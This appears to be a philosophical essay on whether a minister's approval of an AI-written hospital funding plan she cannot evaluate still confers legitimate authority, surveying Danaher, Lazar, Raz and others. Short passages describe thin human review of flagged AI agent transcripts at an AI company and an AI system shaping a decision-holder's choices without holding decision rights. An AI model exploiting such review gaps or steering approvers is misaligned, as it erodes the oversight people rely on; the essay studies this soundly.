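# Whether human authority can stay legitimate when people can no longer evaluate the decisions they approve

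## What authority, legitimacy and evaluation mean, and when the problem arises

Governments and companies usually require a named person to approve an important decision before it takes effect. AI systems now write a growing share of the proposals these people receive, and some arrive too fast, or rest on reasoning too obscure, for them to judge. Whether such approval still gives a decision legitimate authority matters to both political philosophers and lawyers. In practice, it is unclear who should be accountable for a decision that the approver could not judge.

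In a hypothetical parliamentary democracy, the health minister has to approve next year's funding plan for the country's 120 public hospitals. An AI system wrote the plan using thousands of interacting estimates. The plan closes some maternity wards, expands stroke care in the north and moves money between regions. The minister reads the summary, asks a few questions and gets fluent answers. If she were also shown a plan that would leave patients distinctly worse off, she would have about a 50% chance of picking the better one. She signs the AI's plan, which by statute puts it into effect, and the hospitals now have to follow it. Nobody lied or broke a rule, and the plan may well be excellent.

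The minister approved the plan but could not evaluate it. Approval is the formal act, such as a signature, a vote or a click, by which a person (the approver) makes a proposed decision take effect. Evaluation means judging a decision on its merits, well enough to tell a good proposal from a bad one more often than chance. This standard is low, since someone who picked the better of two plans 60 times in 100 would meet it. It also doesn't require understanding how the plan came about, just as a diner can tell good soup from bad without seeing the recipe. The minister still couldn't meet it, because she had no way to try the plan before the hospitals had to live with it. Signing because the system's last five plans worked out may be sensible, but it isn't evaluation, because she would be judging the system rather than the plan.

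The paperwork can look the same either way. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that a record may show which company executives signed but not the grounds they accepted.

### Authority and legitimacy

Authority is the right to make decisions that bind others or direct an agent. Someone can have the power to do this without the right, as when a mugger makes a passer-by hand over a wallet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) makes a similar distinction for states. A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey it, in large part because they think it has the right to command. It has authority in the moral sense only if it actually has that right.

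The same entry separates theoretical from practical authority, and the minister's case depends on this distinction. A doctor's diagnosis is a reason to believe something, which makes the doctor a theoretical authority. A practical authority issues directives, which are reasons to act. The AI system may be a much better theoretical authority on hospital funding than the minister, but it has no practical authority, because no hospital manager has to act until she signs. She keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide, even if she has lost real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome.

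Legitimacy is the moral standing that power has when the right people hold it and use it in the right way. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) asks what a power is for, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good ends answer only the first question. Exercising power over people limits their freedom, places them below those who hold it, and may take away their shared say in how they live. In Lazar's account, good results can outweigh these objections, but only proper procedure and proper authority can fully answer them.

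Lazar's example is contact tracing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tracing apps could work well on ordinary phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google built, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support the health services' manual tracing. They may have struck the right balance, but Lazar objects that the public health authorities of democracies should have made that decision. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) makes a similar point with a medical example. A system can recommend statistically sound care and leave the patient unable to understand or contest the trade-off, and reducing its errors would not solve that problem.

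Sociologists often use "legitimacy" differently, to mean that people believe a power is rightful. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) follows this tradition and warns that decisions without comprehensible reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. People can be wrong about whether a power is rightful. Voters might applaud the hospital plan because they wrongly suppose that the minister studied it, or loathe a plan that she had every right to impose. The puzzle about the minister is a moral one, so a survey of what voters believe cannot settle it.

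### Why a directive binds whatever its merits

Ordinary reasons for doing something come from its merits; for example, a reason to exercise is that it makes people healthier. A valid directive, by contrast, binds because of who issued it rather than its merits. Philosophers of law call this feature content-independence.

Adams's *In Defense of Content-Independence* explains the idea with a parent who tells a child to go to bed. The child would also have to obey if the parent said "eat your peas" instead, but not if a stranger said "go to bed". In Adams's definition, a command is a kind of container, and the act it calls for is its content. The command is a content-independent reason if changing its content changes which act the person has reason to do, but not whether they have a reason or how much it weighs.

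We can make the same swaps with the hospital plan. If the minister signs the worse plan, hospital managers have just as much of a duty to carry it out. If an intern signs the good plan instead, or the AI system sends it straight to the hospitals, they have no such duty.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that a directive also excludes some competing reasons from consideration. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration, an employee instructed to do one task should not abandon it for a more efficient one, though a manager's authority may well not extend to dangerous or immoral tasks. Defenders of content-independence need to account for such limits, because grossly unjust laws do not seem to bind anyone. John Locke, who grounded authority in consent, held that no consent could empower a ruler to enslave his subjects. Some philosophers reject content-independence altogether.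 Philosophical anarchists such as Robert Paul Wolff do not see how a morally autonomous person could disregard the character of an act because somebody commanded it. Others believe in political obligation but do not think it has to be content-independent.

Content-independence explains why hospital managers need not evaluate the plan before they follow it, but not whether the minister had to evaluate it before she issued it. Holding the office may be enough to make her the right source of a directive. Or the office may include a duty to evaluate directives before issuing them, in which case a minister who cannot do so is no longer quite the source that the managers have a duty to obey.

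### Authority over the system and authority over people

"Human authority over AI" can mean two relations, which people often confuse. One is between people and the AI system, and concerns who may instruct it, correct it or switch it off. AI companies write rules for this. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every instruction and policy has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. A user who wants the model to mock them can therefore override a default rule against abuse, but no user can override the rule against helping to build a bomb. *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes a hierarchy of Anthropic, the businesses that build on the model, and its users. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for instance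 by telling it to stop, but adds that this does not mean blind obedience.

The other relation is between the approver and the people the decision affects, in this case patients, nurses and taxpayers. A minister who took office in a coup might have a perfectly obedient AI system but no authority over any hospital. The more pressing worry is that a system could shape the decisions of a lawful minister whom hospitals are obliged to obey. It could do so without disobeying anyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, notes that a system may influence the person who holds the decision rights without holding any itself. A reliable off switch would show that people control the system, but it would not give a patient whose maternity ward has closed a reason to accept the closure.

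### Four ways of failing to evaluate

The minister may have failed for any of several reasons, which call for different remedies. She may have lacked time, expertise, or access to the grounds, for example because a supplier kept the model secret. Or she may have had all three, but the grounds were ones no human could follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives nearly the same list of what a reviewer needs (information, competence and time) and adds a practical ability to refuse, which is more a matter of power than of judgment. The list omits the case in which a reviewer has everything on it and still cannot follow the grounds.

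People in authority have often lacked the time, expertise or access to evaluate what they approve. Ministers sign papers they have only skimmed, on subjects their civil servants know far better. Company boards approve accounts that most directors could not audit, and heads of government act on intelligence whose sources they never learn. These arrangements were tolerable, when they were tolerable, because somebody could evaluate the decision. The minister could call in the civil servant who wrote the submission and knew the reasons behind it. A second auditor could check the first one's work. More time, a hired expert or an order to disclose would each have helped.

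Decisions based on grounds that no human could follow are new, at least as a routine part of government and business. No expert can be called in to evaluate them. Mathematicians have a partial solution, because a computer can check each step of an AI-written proof that no person has followed, but no such checker exists for a hospital budget. The line between grounds that no human could follow and grounds that no one has time to follow is blurry. A team of analysts might work through the minister's thousands of estimates in ten years, but she has only until the start of the financial year. The distinction makes little difference to her, but it matters more to anyone deciding whether to spend money on analysts.

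### Where reviewers already fall behind

In software, the old shortages are getting worse. Programmers submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reads and approves before it joins the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at a company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before.

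A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, so these counts do not prove that people stopped evaluating. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise either, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, although that measure would miss slower damage. Reviewers' own reports are less reassuring. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational. Among those asked to compare their work with the time before AI wrote code, 47% said it was now more common for them to review less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said it was less common. Similarly, 49% said they more often met authors who could not explain or justify their own change, while 26% said this happened less often. One developer said of colleagues in a rush that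 "they want an approval, they don't want a review." These comparisons rest on roughly 240 to 320 answers each, and most respondents with experience of AI review tools thought the tools had improved their reviewing.

The answer about authors matters most for the minister. An author who cannot explain a change is like a civil servant who cannot explain a submission. The minister can no longer resolve doubts about the submission by calling in the civil servant to explain it.

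AI companies face a larger version of this problem. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Reviewers may learn a great deal from 50 well-chosen transcripts, but other AI systems do much of the choosing. Senior staff still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to release a model, but they rely partly on test results that AI agents have filtered and analysed, so their position is similar to the minister's.

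### Four positions

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that some governing decisions are legitimate only if a human authority is present in the act of deciding, however good the system's output is. The minister was present, but whether that was enough depends on where authority comes from.

On the understanding view, authority loses legitimacy when people can no longer understand the reasons for its decisions. The minister's signature cannot make up for that, even if the plan is good.

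On the competence view, authority belongs to whoever decides best, so if the AI system reliably plans better than the minister, it has a stronger claim to decide than she does.

According to the authorisation view, a person's authority comes from being entitled to decide, regardless of what they know. The minister holds her office lawfully and acted within her powers when she signed the plan, so it binds the hospitals.

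Supporters of the delegation view think that authority survives if the approver can choose, monitor and replace the agent who evaluates the decision. On this view, the minister may sign a decision she cannot judge if she has this control over the person or system that judges it for her.

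## The view that legitimate authority requires understanding

One of the best-known arguments for the understanding view concerns software in government. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean governance in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. A tax office is partly algocratic if software picks out the people it audits, even when an official has to order each audit. Danaher is troubled by the opacity of such systems, because the people affected by a decision may be unable to understand the grounds for it. He sets aside the more familiar complaint that these systems gather people's data without their knowledge.

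He argues that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, because legitimate decision procedures must allow people to participate in them and understand them, and this reliance leaves less room for both.

Danaher bases the premise about comprehension on the work of the political philosopher David Estlund, who holds that rulers must be able to justify their procedures in terms that the people subject to them can understand. Estlund used this requirement to argue against epistocracy, rule by those who know more, and Danaher applies it to software. But Danaher thinks that both procedure and results matter, because a court shouldn't mistreat witnesses even if that would make its verdicts more accurate, and people should be able to object to terrible decisions even if the process was respectful. So opacity counts against a system, but good results may outweigh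 it.

Danaher illustrates the premise about algorithms with Amazon's warehouses. People used to stock warehouses by storing similar items together, and anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's "chaotic storage" system gives every incoming item a barcode and sends it to whatever shelf has space, so a novel may sit beside a frying pan. This wastes less and moves stock faster, but workers can't find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. They know what the system is for but can't follow how it works. Danaher expects the same to happen in government, as systems that people can more or less follow become too complex for anyone to understand.

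The example shows how people can lose understanding without anyone intending it. But it is less worrying than the cases it stands for, because a warehouse manager can see within minutes whether a worker came back with the right item. She can evaluate the system's output without understanding the system, whereas the minister who signed the hospital plan could neither understand the system nor evaluate its output.

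Danaher argues that citizens need more than the warehouse worker's kind of knowledge. It isn't enough for a taxpayer to know that the software finds likely tax evaders, because the state coerces people, and it fails to respect them as moral equals if all they know is that its system tends to get good results. He thinks they must be able to scrutinise and argue with the factors the system relies on. They need not understand it in fine detail, but he doesn't say how much detail is enough, so it is unclear whether a list of the ten most important factors behind the hospital plan would satisfy him.

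Danaher sees three obstacles to building systems that people can follow. Companies and agencies hide how their systems work to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming them. Machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot find out why they produced a particular output. Programmers also add new algorithms to old ones, so a decision may come from tangled code that many teams wrote. Having human programmers behind every system doesn't help much, because they may not understand it either, and if they do, citizens are still ruled by the few people who understand the system.

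### Four remedies

Danaher doesn't want to ban these systems. They could help understaffed tax offices catch evaders, and a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than an official. Instead, he looks for ways to keep people involved, and finds fault with four of them.

The European Union's 1995 data protection directive already gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Human review is the obvious remedy, but a reviewer can check little if nobody can interpret the system. Even if the law allows only interpretable systems, ordinary citizens and judges will still need experts to tell them what a system does. They will rarely have the confidence to contradict those experts, who would then become a new ruling class.

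Drugs or implants that improve human thinking might help people keep up, as Danaher had proposed in 2013. Modest enhancement would bring more people up to the level of the cleverest humans. That might stop experts from dominating everyone else, but even the cleverest humans cannot follow a system that draws on billions of data points. Danaher also notes that current enhancements do little, and that better ones might go only to the rich.

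Some technologists recommend "sousveillance", or watching from below, in which citizens turn cameras and recorders on the powerful. Its leading advocate, Steve Mann, argues that people could then confront a bureaucracy with documentary evidence instead of testimony alone. Danaher replies that people can collect data without understanding it. A video of the minister signing the hospital plan would prove that she signed it, but a patient could not learn from it why her maternity ward closed.

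Personal AI assistants might supply the missing understanding, if every citizen had one to explain the government's algorithms. Danaher objects that companies and governments control the large datasets, and that citizens would depend on whoever built their assistant. He also expects citizens to defer to their assistants. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, top players could be at a disadvantage because they second-guessed the machine too often. He thinks legitimate participation requires conscious understanding, which people don't get when a calculator does a hard sum for them. Merging human minds with the algorithms might provide that understanding, but he considers this fanciful and doubts that individual citizens would still exist afterwards.

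This last remedy was mostly an idea in 2016. Now anyone with a phone can ask an assistant about a hospital plan. It will put the jargon into plain words and answer follow-up questions, which helps a lot with ordinary complexity. But a citizen who can't check the plan can't easily check the assistant's account of it either, even if the answers are as fluent as the ones the minister got.

Danaher thinks it might work to legally restrict government to systems that human experts can follow, while using enhancement to turn more people into experts. He isn't optimistic, though. Without enhancement, his proposal leaves only review by experts, which he regards as replacing one threat with another. Readers less worried about experts than Danaher is may conclude that human review of interpretable systems would solve most of the problem.

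### Publicity as part of legitimacy

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it. Lazar (2022) does engage with it in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, and he asks for less than Danaher does. The paper returns in more detail to his questions about power (what it is for, how its holders use it and who they are). On how power is used, he requires the powerful to stay within limits, apply known rules consistently, and face people who can challenge and eventually replace them. He assumes that the right to govern comes from democratic authorisation, which resembles the authorisation view, except that he thinks authorisation fails if people do not know what they are authorising.

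Lazar therefore adds a publicity requirement: a reasonably competent citizen must be able to tell whether those in power have the right to govern and are using it properly. He treats publicity as part of legitimacy itself, not just a way of policing it. He argues that even a state that uses its power for good ends could not be legitimate if its citizens could never find out whether it follows proper procedures or has any right to rule, partly because nobody can hold rulers to account for breaches that nobody can detect. He also argues that social relations are partly made up of how the people in them understand them, so a government does not treat people as equals if they cannot tell whether it does.

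The argument from equality is easier to resist. A teacher who marks essays without looking at the names, and never reveals how she marked them, may have treated every pupil equally. Her pupils have good reason to want assurance of that, but lacking it doesn't obviously deprive them of equality. Lazar's claim is more plausible for a lasting relationship, such as the one between a state and its citizens, than for a single decision.

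Lazar also compares authorisation to consent, since both make it permissible for someone to do what would otherwise be wrong. Consent counts for little if people don't know what they are consenting to. It usually has to be public as well. For example, if you lend a friend your car while you are abroad and tell nobody, a neighbour who sees him about to drive off has good reason to stop him. People also need to know whether consent still stands, so that they can withdraw it. He thinks all of this applies to governments that exercise power in secret.

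To show what secrecy does to authority, Lazar describes a town that decides to deputise 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. A real constable's order would give you some reason to obey, but this one cannot prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give these people authority and failed.

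This is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the minister's case. Everyone knows who she is, and anyone can look up the statute that lets her sign the plan, but nobody can see why the plan closes one ward rather than another. The example of the litter constables shows that an office has to be public. Showing that the reasoning has to be public too takes a different argument.

Lazar argues by comparing two people who make exactly the same choices. One bases every decision on a horoscope, and their life happens to go very well, while the other understands why the choices are right. Lazar thinks the person who follows horoscopes is less self-determining. In the same way, a community governs itself less if it has no idea why its representatives decide as they do.

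This example is persuasive partly because the astrologer was merely lucky. Suppose the horoscopes had been right about jobs, houses and marriages for thirty years, and careful researchers had confirmed it. Following them would then look about as sensible as following a doctor's advice. The person would still be giving something up, but people do that every day to get better decisions. Lazar can accept this, because he claims only that relying on opaque processes leaves a community less self-determining than it could be.

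### What citizens would have to be able to check

Lazar's standard is what a reasonably competent citizen could verify, so nobody has to be able to follow a model's internals. The explanations may cover a whole decision system rather than each decision. Officials need not explain everything in advance, as long as they can do so when the public asks. Where secrecy is necessary, as with military uses of AI, they can explain themselves privately to elected representatives.

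For the hospital plan, the government would have to show which rules the system applied. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, over automated debt notices to benefit recipients, this kind of explanation revealed a rule that the government had no right to apply. The government would also have to disclose the data behind the hospital plan, and show that the plan treats similar regions alike and would close the same wards if the estimates changed slightly. Finally, it would have to put on record someone's value judgement about how long a drive to a maternity ward is too long, and the chain of people who authorised the plan, from the supplier's engineers through the minister to the voters.

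A citizen could check most of this without working through thousands of estimates. But these checks cover only whether officials used their power properly, and a bad plan could pass them. So on Lazar's account, a minister who cannot evaluate a plan may still be able to issue it legitimately, which makes his version of the understanding view more lenient than it first sounds. He also wants the powerful to make the right decision for the right reasons, for example without mistaking a correlation for a cause. This demand is harder to meet, because to check it for the hospital plan, someone would have to come close to evaluating the plan.

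*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* likewise accepts substitutes where nobody can explain individual decisions. Those in charge can publish stable principles for what a system will and will not do, send short letters giving reasons to people seriously affected by a decision, and offer a predictable way to ask someone to review it. The letters would satisfy Lazar only if they gave the real reasons.

### When accuracy might be enough

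Many patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. One could argue that if people accept this when their health is at stake, they should also accept government decisions that officials can't explain. Lazar replies that the same reasoning would excuse a wise and benign dictator. He also thinks medicine has three features that government often lacks: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients in a well-run health system have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. By contrast, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because software predicts he would be rearrested, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

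The point about dictators works against people who think only accuracy matters, but it is less effective against someone who wants an elected government to use an opaque tool because the tool is better. Against that person Lazar has to rely on the three features, so his position depends on whether a system has them. A system that reads scans in one of the minister's hospitals could have all three, and its opacity would then matter much less. The funding plan lacks at least the first, because nobody can run a randomised trial on a single national budget.

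### Whether opacity is itself the wrong

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites an account of publicity by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari. It requires that an authority connect its decision to the relevant facts and rules, and that the people affected have access to those reasons. Even a fully transparent system could fail the first requirement. Police may fine a driver because they measured the car's speed, but not because people who own sports cars tend to speed. Machine-learning systems typically classify a person by statistical similarity to others, which is more like the sports-car reasoning. This is a serious objection to using them to sentence a defendant or refuse a benefit. It is a weaker objection to the hospital plan, since statistics about populations are the right kind of reason for moving money between regions.

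These three writers are fairly permissive. They conclude that a government may use systems whose reasons nobody can access, provided it tells the public why it is adopting them and keeps automation out of the institutions that hear appeals.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account of opacity is too simple. Opacity can make a government illegitimate only by leading it to violate its obligations to the public and the public's rights. Algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore have less force against them than against human rulers, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

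Volkov has a good point about consequences. Lazar's argument from accountability also appeals to consequences, since it objects to secrecy because of what secrecy lets rulers get away with. But Volkov's conclusion fits a system that governs on its own better than one that writes proposals for a minister. The minister owes the public an account of her decisions whether a civil servant or a machine drafted them, and she is at fault if she can't give one.

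### Explanations can shift power

If the public does have a right to explanations, a further question is who gains power from each kind of explanation. Pamuk takes this up in *Beyond Transparency*, beginning with a case where the government gave almost no explanation. In March 2025 the US State Department announced a policy called "Catch and Revoke", under which an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. News outlets reported 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half. The students saw no evidence against them, and the government did not explain how it was using the tool.

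A popular remedy is the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have changed the outcome. An immigration system might tell an applicant that she would have got her residence permit with more money in the bank. This is useful to her, but Pamuk points out that she has to take it on trust, and that it gives the state new power over her. A child-protection system might advise parents to move house or give up alcohol to keep their child. They would have little choice but to try, even if the advice made no sense to them.

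Technical transparency, which is closer to what Danaher wanted, has a different drawback. Software can estimate which inputs contributed most to a decision, but most people need an expert to interpret the results, and those experts often work for the companies that build the systems. A rule meant to help citizens check on their government would then leave both citizens and officials dependent on contractors. This example makes Danaher's fear of a new expert class look more realistic.

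Pamuk would have officials justify the system as a whole by explaining why it pursues the goals it does, how well its makers trained it to pursue them, and who benefits and who loses. Citizens can argue about much of this without statistics. They could debate, for instance, whether better stroke care in the north is worth longer drives for women in labour elsewhere. But somebody has to predict who will benefit and who will lose, and for the hospital plan the AI system makes those predictions. The public could dispute the system's goals at once, but would have to wait for the results to find out whether the system's predictions about the trade-off were right.

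### Whether existing governments would pass

If a government is legitimate only when its citizens understand how it decides, then probably no government has ever been legitimate. In *Legitimacy and Automated Decisions*, Chomanski (2022) examines this view with real voters and officials in mind. He starts with a weaker version, in which people's inability to understand a decision is a reason to think it less legitimate, but not a conclusive one.

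Even the weaker version places some demands on governments. Chomanski imagines a city that must consult its residents before it changes a law, and that holds the meeting in a place they can reach only by helicopter. Few residents can afford to attend, even though all of them are allowed to. In the same way, a government cannot call its software comprehensible just because anyone could learn to understand it with enough time and money. The problem is worse if the government uses the software mainly on poor people, who can least afford to learn how it works.

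He then argues from the other direction, using the example of Queen Oona, who tries criminal cases. Ideally she would weigh the evidence carefully and explain her reasons truthfully. A more realistic Oona is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. Chomanski thinks it would be an improvement if she took advice from a sage who never explains himself, provided that independent auditors had found that the advice made her verdicts more accurate. He thinks it would be better still if Oona developed her own knack for reaching correct verdicts, even if she couldn't explain how she did it. He argues that if we would accept that, we should also accept her deferring to the sage whenever they disagree, as long as this makes her equally accurate, because she can't give reasons in either case.

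Chomanski adds that human judges are less transparent than they seem. In one study of bail decisions, judges said they considered a defendant's ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. Voters have little incentive to study policy, since a single vote is so unlikely to change anything. He suggests voters may have little to lose from government by algorithm.

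This argument depends on the auditors knowing how often Oona and the sage are right. For that they need an independent way to tell the guilty from the innocent, and nobody can audit the minister's plan like that before she signs it. Lazar would also object much earlier in the argument, because nobody democratically authorised Oona to judge anyone, however well she explains herself.

The bail study supports Lazar's reply to the complaint that human reasons are as opaque as a machine's. He argues that institutions can explain decisions without analysing anyone's private motives, by showing which procedures officials followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated like cases alike and who authorised them. The bail researchers worked out what the judges were doing by comparing their decisions with the prosecutors' recommendations. Auditors could do the same with software, and probably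 more easily, since they can run it again with different inputs. But the study also shows that the reasons officials give may not be the ones they acted on.

As for ignorant voters, not bothering to check is different from not being able to. Most people will never read a hospital budget, but a journalist, an opposition politician or a retired hospital accountant could usually read an old-fashioned one and tell everyone else what was wrong with it. Lazar requires only that this be possible. Danaher's premise, read strictly, requires more, and most modern governments would fail it, which makes it a poor argument against AI in particular. He half accepts that they would fail, since he calls our present deference to experts a compromise that we should probably give up if we could. Lazar's version is stronger, because a public in which some people can check on the government is in a different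 position from one in which nobody can.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimacy tend to assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. John Rawls, for example, wanted the state to justify its power with reasons accessible to all citizens. Joseph Raz's theory doesn't require subjects to follow an authority's reasoning, but it still assumes that they can assess its track record. Central banks and constitutional courts have more expertise than the public, but legislatures can still monitor them. Rost considers a hypothetical superintelligent authority that nobody could monitor. Safeguards that normally back each other up would fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the authority. Rost thinks that better institutions might keep its powers from spreading, but that the loss of reasons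 the public can follow calls for new political theory.

The minister's case falls between that of a central bank's overseers and Rost's hypothetical. Lazar and Chomanski both treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, which suits such a case, but hospital managers either have a duty to carry out the plan or they don't. Presumably a plan that is less legitimate than it should be can still bind them, just as a badly explained law does. If so, the understanding view gives patients a serious complaint against the minister and a right to demand explanations, but it doesn't entitle the managers to keep the maternity wards open.

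## The view that authority should follow competence

If an AI system reliably plans hospitals better than the minister does, it is fair to ask why its plan should need her signature. Plato raised a similar doubt about democracy in the *Republic*. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, gives a modern version, asking why we shouldn't leave decisions about state power to political experts when we let only trained people fly planes or perform root canals. A common reply is that there are no political experts. Rondel points out that this makes democracy a fallback, since someone who gives that reply could still agree that experts should rule if they existed. AI makes the reply riskier, because a system might turn out to be such an expert, at least on some policy questions.

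David Estlund, the critic of epistocracy on whom Danaher draws, set out the argument for it. According to this argument, there are true standards for judging political decisions, some people know these standards better than others, and their knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else. Therefore the people who know best should rule.

Few people would deny that some hospital plans are better than others. It is less clear that the AI system knows best in Estlund's sense, because he means knowledge of what ought to be done. A system could predict stroke deaths very accurately and still have no special insight into how many longer drives for women in labour would be justified to prevent one death. Estlund also rejects the inference that knowing better gives someone authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

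### Mill, Arneson and Brennan

Defenders of the competence view have mostly wanted to adjust elections rather than abolish them. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed giving most adults, including women, a vote, and educated people more than one. He would have treated occupation as rough evidence of competence, so a foreman would get more votes than a labourer. Poor people could earn extra votes by passing an exam, but wealth alone would not earn anyone an extra vote. Mill didn't trust competence on its own, because people who know more can use their knowledge to help themselves, so he also wanted to ensure that educated voters never had enough votes to pass laws favouring their own class.

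The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that a vote is a small share of power over other people, and that no one has a basic right to such power. He thinks we should choose whichever form of government leads to the most just outcomes. That may well be democracy, but if another form worked better, he thinks voters would have no grounds to complain about losing their say.

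On this view, the case for democracy depends on how well voters judge. Rondel discusses Aristotle's claim that the many can judge better than a few good people, and notes that this holds only if each person does better than chance. Suppose 101 people vote independently on two plans, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will pick it about 98% of the time. If each has only a 50% chance, the majority also has a 50% chance, no matter how many people vote. Voters who share a prejudice can do even worse. So if the public cannot evaluate AI-written plans at all, a referendum on them would be no more accurate than the minister.

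In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan compares electorates to juries. It would be unjust to punish a defendant on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence or couldn't follow it. Brennan thinks that citizens have a similar right not to be governed by incompetent decisions, and that electorates often violate it. He considers several remedies, such as requiring voters to pass a test or letting a council of well-informed citizens veto laws. In another, everyone votes and takes a short test of political knowledge, and the government uses statistics to calculate how the public would have voted if everyone had got full marks.

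Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's objection by claiming only that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, not that competence entitles anyone to rule. This gives patients a good argument against a minister who closes their maternity ward without being able to tell whether that is wise. But she could reply that she and the system together made a competent decision. Brennan's principle doesn't obviously settle whether that is enough. A defendant might still object if the jurors slept through his trial and then copied the verdict of a very accurate machine.

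### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz developed the most influential theory of how competence can give someone authority. He called it the service conception because he thought authorities exist to help people do what they already have good reason to do.

According to Raz's dependence thesis, directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. Rondel illustrates this with an arbitrator, who should settle a dispute using the reasons that already bear on it. Likewise, the hospital plan should rest on reasons such as saving lives and not wasting money, and the minister shouldn't move a stroke unit to help her party win a seat.

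The normal justification thesis explains why anyone should listen to the arbitrator. According to the thesis, someone normally has authority over other people if they would better follow the reasons that apply to them by treating that person's directives as binding than by deciding for themselves. For example, drivers in New Jersey may balance safety and speed better by obeying the state's speed limits than by choosing their own speeds.

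According to Raz's pre-emption thesis, a directive replaces the reasons it rests on and excludes some competing reasons. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, uses the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The board was supposed to weigh the fun against the danger. A member may think the board got the balance wrong and campaign to change the rule, but she shouldn't inflate a slide on the grounds that fun matters more than the board thought.

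Raz defends setting one's own reasons aside, instead of adding an authority's directive to them, with the example of a financial expert who makes the right decision more often than he does. By the same reasoning, a minister whose AI system chooses better than she does gets the full benefit of its competence only if she stops overruling it. Suppose she picks the better of two plans 60 times in 100, the system does so 80 times, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 44 times, and the system will be right in 32 of those cases. If she always follows the system, she will be right 80 times. If she insists on her own choice in half of the disagreements, without knowing when she is right, she will be right only 70 times.

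Raz's independence condition limits the authority that competence can justify. It leaves people to decide for themselves where doing so is more important than deciding well. Someone might choose a better spouse by obeying a wise aunt, but in many cultures people value making that choice themselves. Parents let children make some bad decisions so that they learn to make good ones. The state may ban a dangerous drug without having the right to tell a patient which permitted treatment to take.

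The condition doesn't obviously protect the minister's judgment, since nobody's life goes worse because she didn't work out the budget for 120 hospitals herself. But a country may have reason to decide for itself how to trade shorter drives to a maternity ward against better stroke care, even if it decides a little worse than a machine would, and the condition might protect that choice. However, Raz's examples mostly concern individuals running their own lives, so someone would have to show that a country's interest in running itself works the same way.

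### Whether the minister has to obey the system

The normal justification thesis seems to put the minister under the system's authority. She has reasons to help patients and spend public money well, and we are assuming she would act on them better by treating the system's plans as binding. But Raz, too, distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. In his example, an unknown, solitary scholar may be the greatest authority on eighteenth-century farming but has no authority over any farmer.

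Hospitals have a duty to follow the system's draft only once the minister signs it, partly because everyone else will then act on it too. Raz thinks that much of a government's value comes from coordinating people like this, and that it can do so only if most people follow it. A government also needs the right and the ability to use force. A system that drafts proposals has no such following and no right or ability to use force, however good its drafts are.

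So on Raz's theory, the system is a source the minister ought to follow, but the hospitals ought to obey her rather than the system. Raz lists other ways of acting well without making each decision oneself, such as setting an alarm clock or fitting a speed limiter to a car. Similarly, a driver with a speed limiter has good reason to leave it on, but the limiter has no right to her obedience.

But the minister's authority over the hospitals now depends partly on whether her directives help them do better. If the system really is better than she is, her directives will help more when she defers to it. She wouldn't lose her authority over one mistake, since Raz doesn't make people check each directive separately. But a minister who regularly overruled a better system would weaken her claim to obedience.

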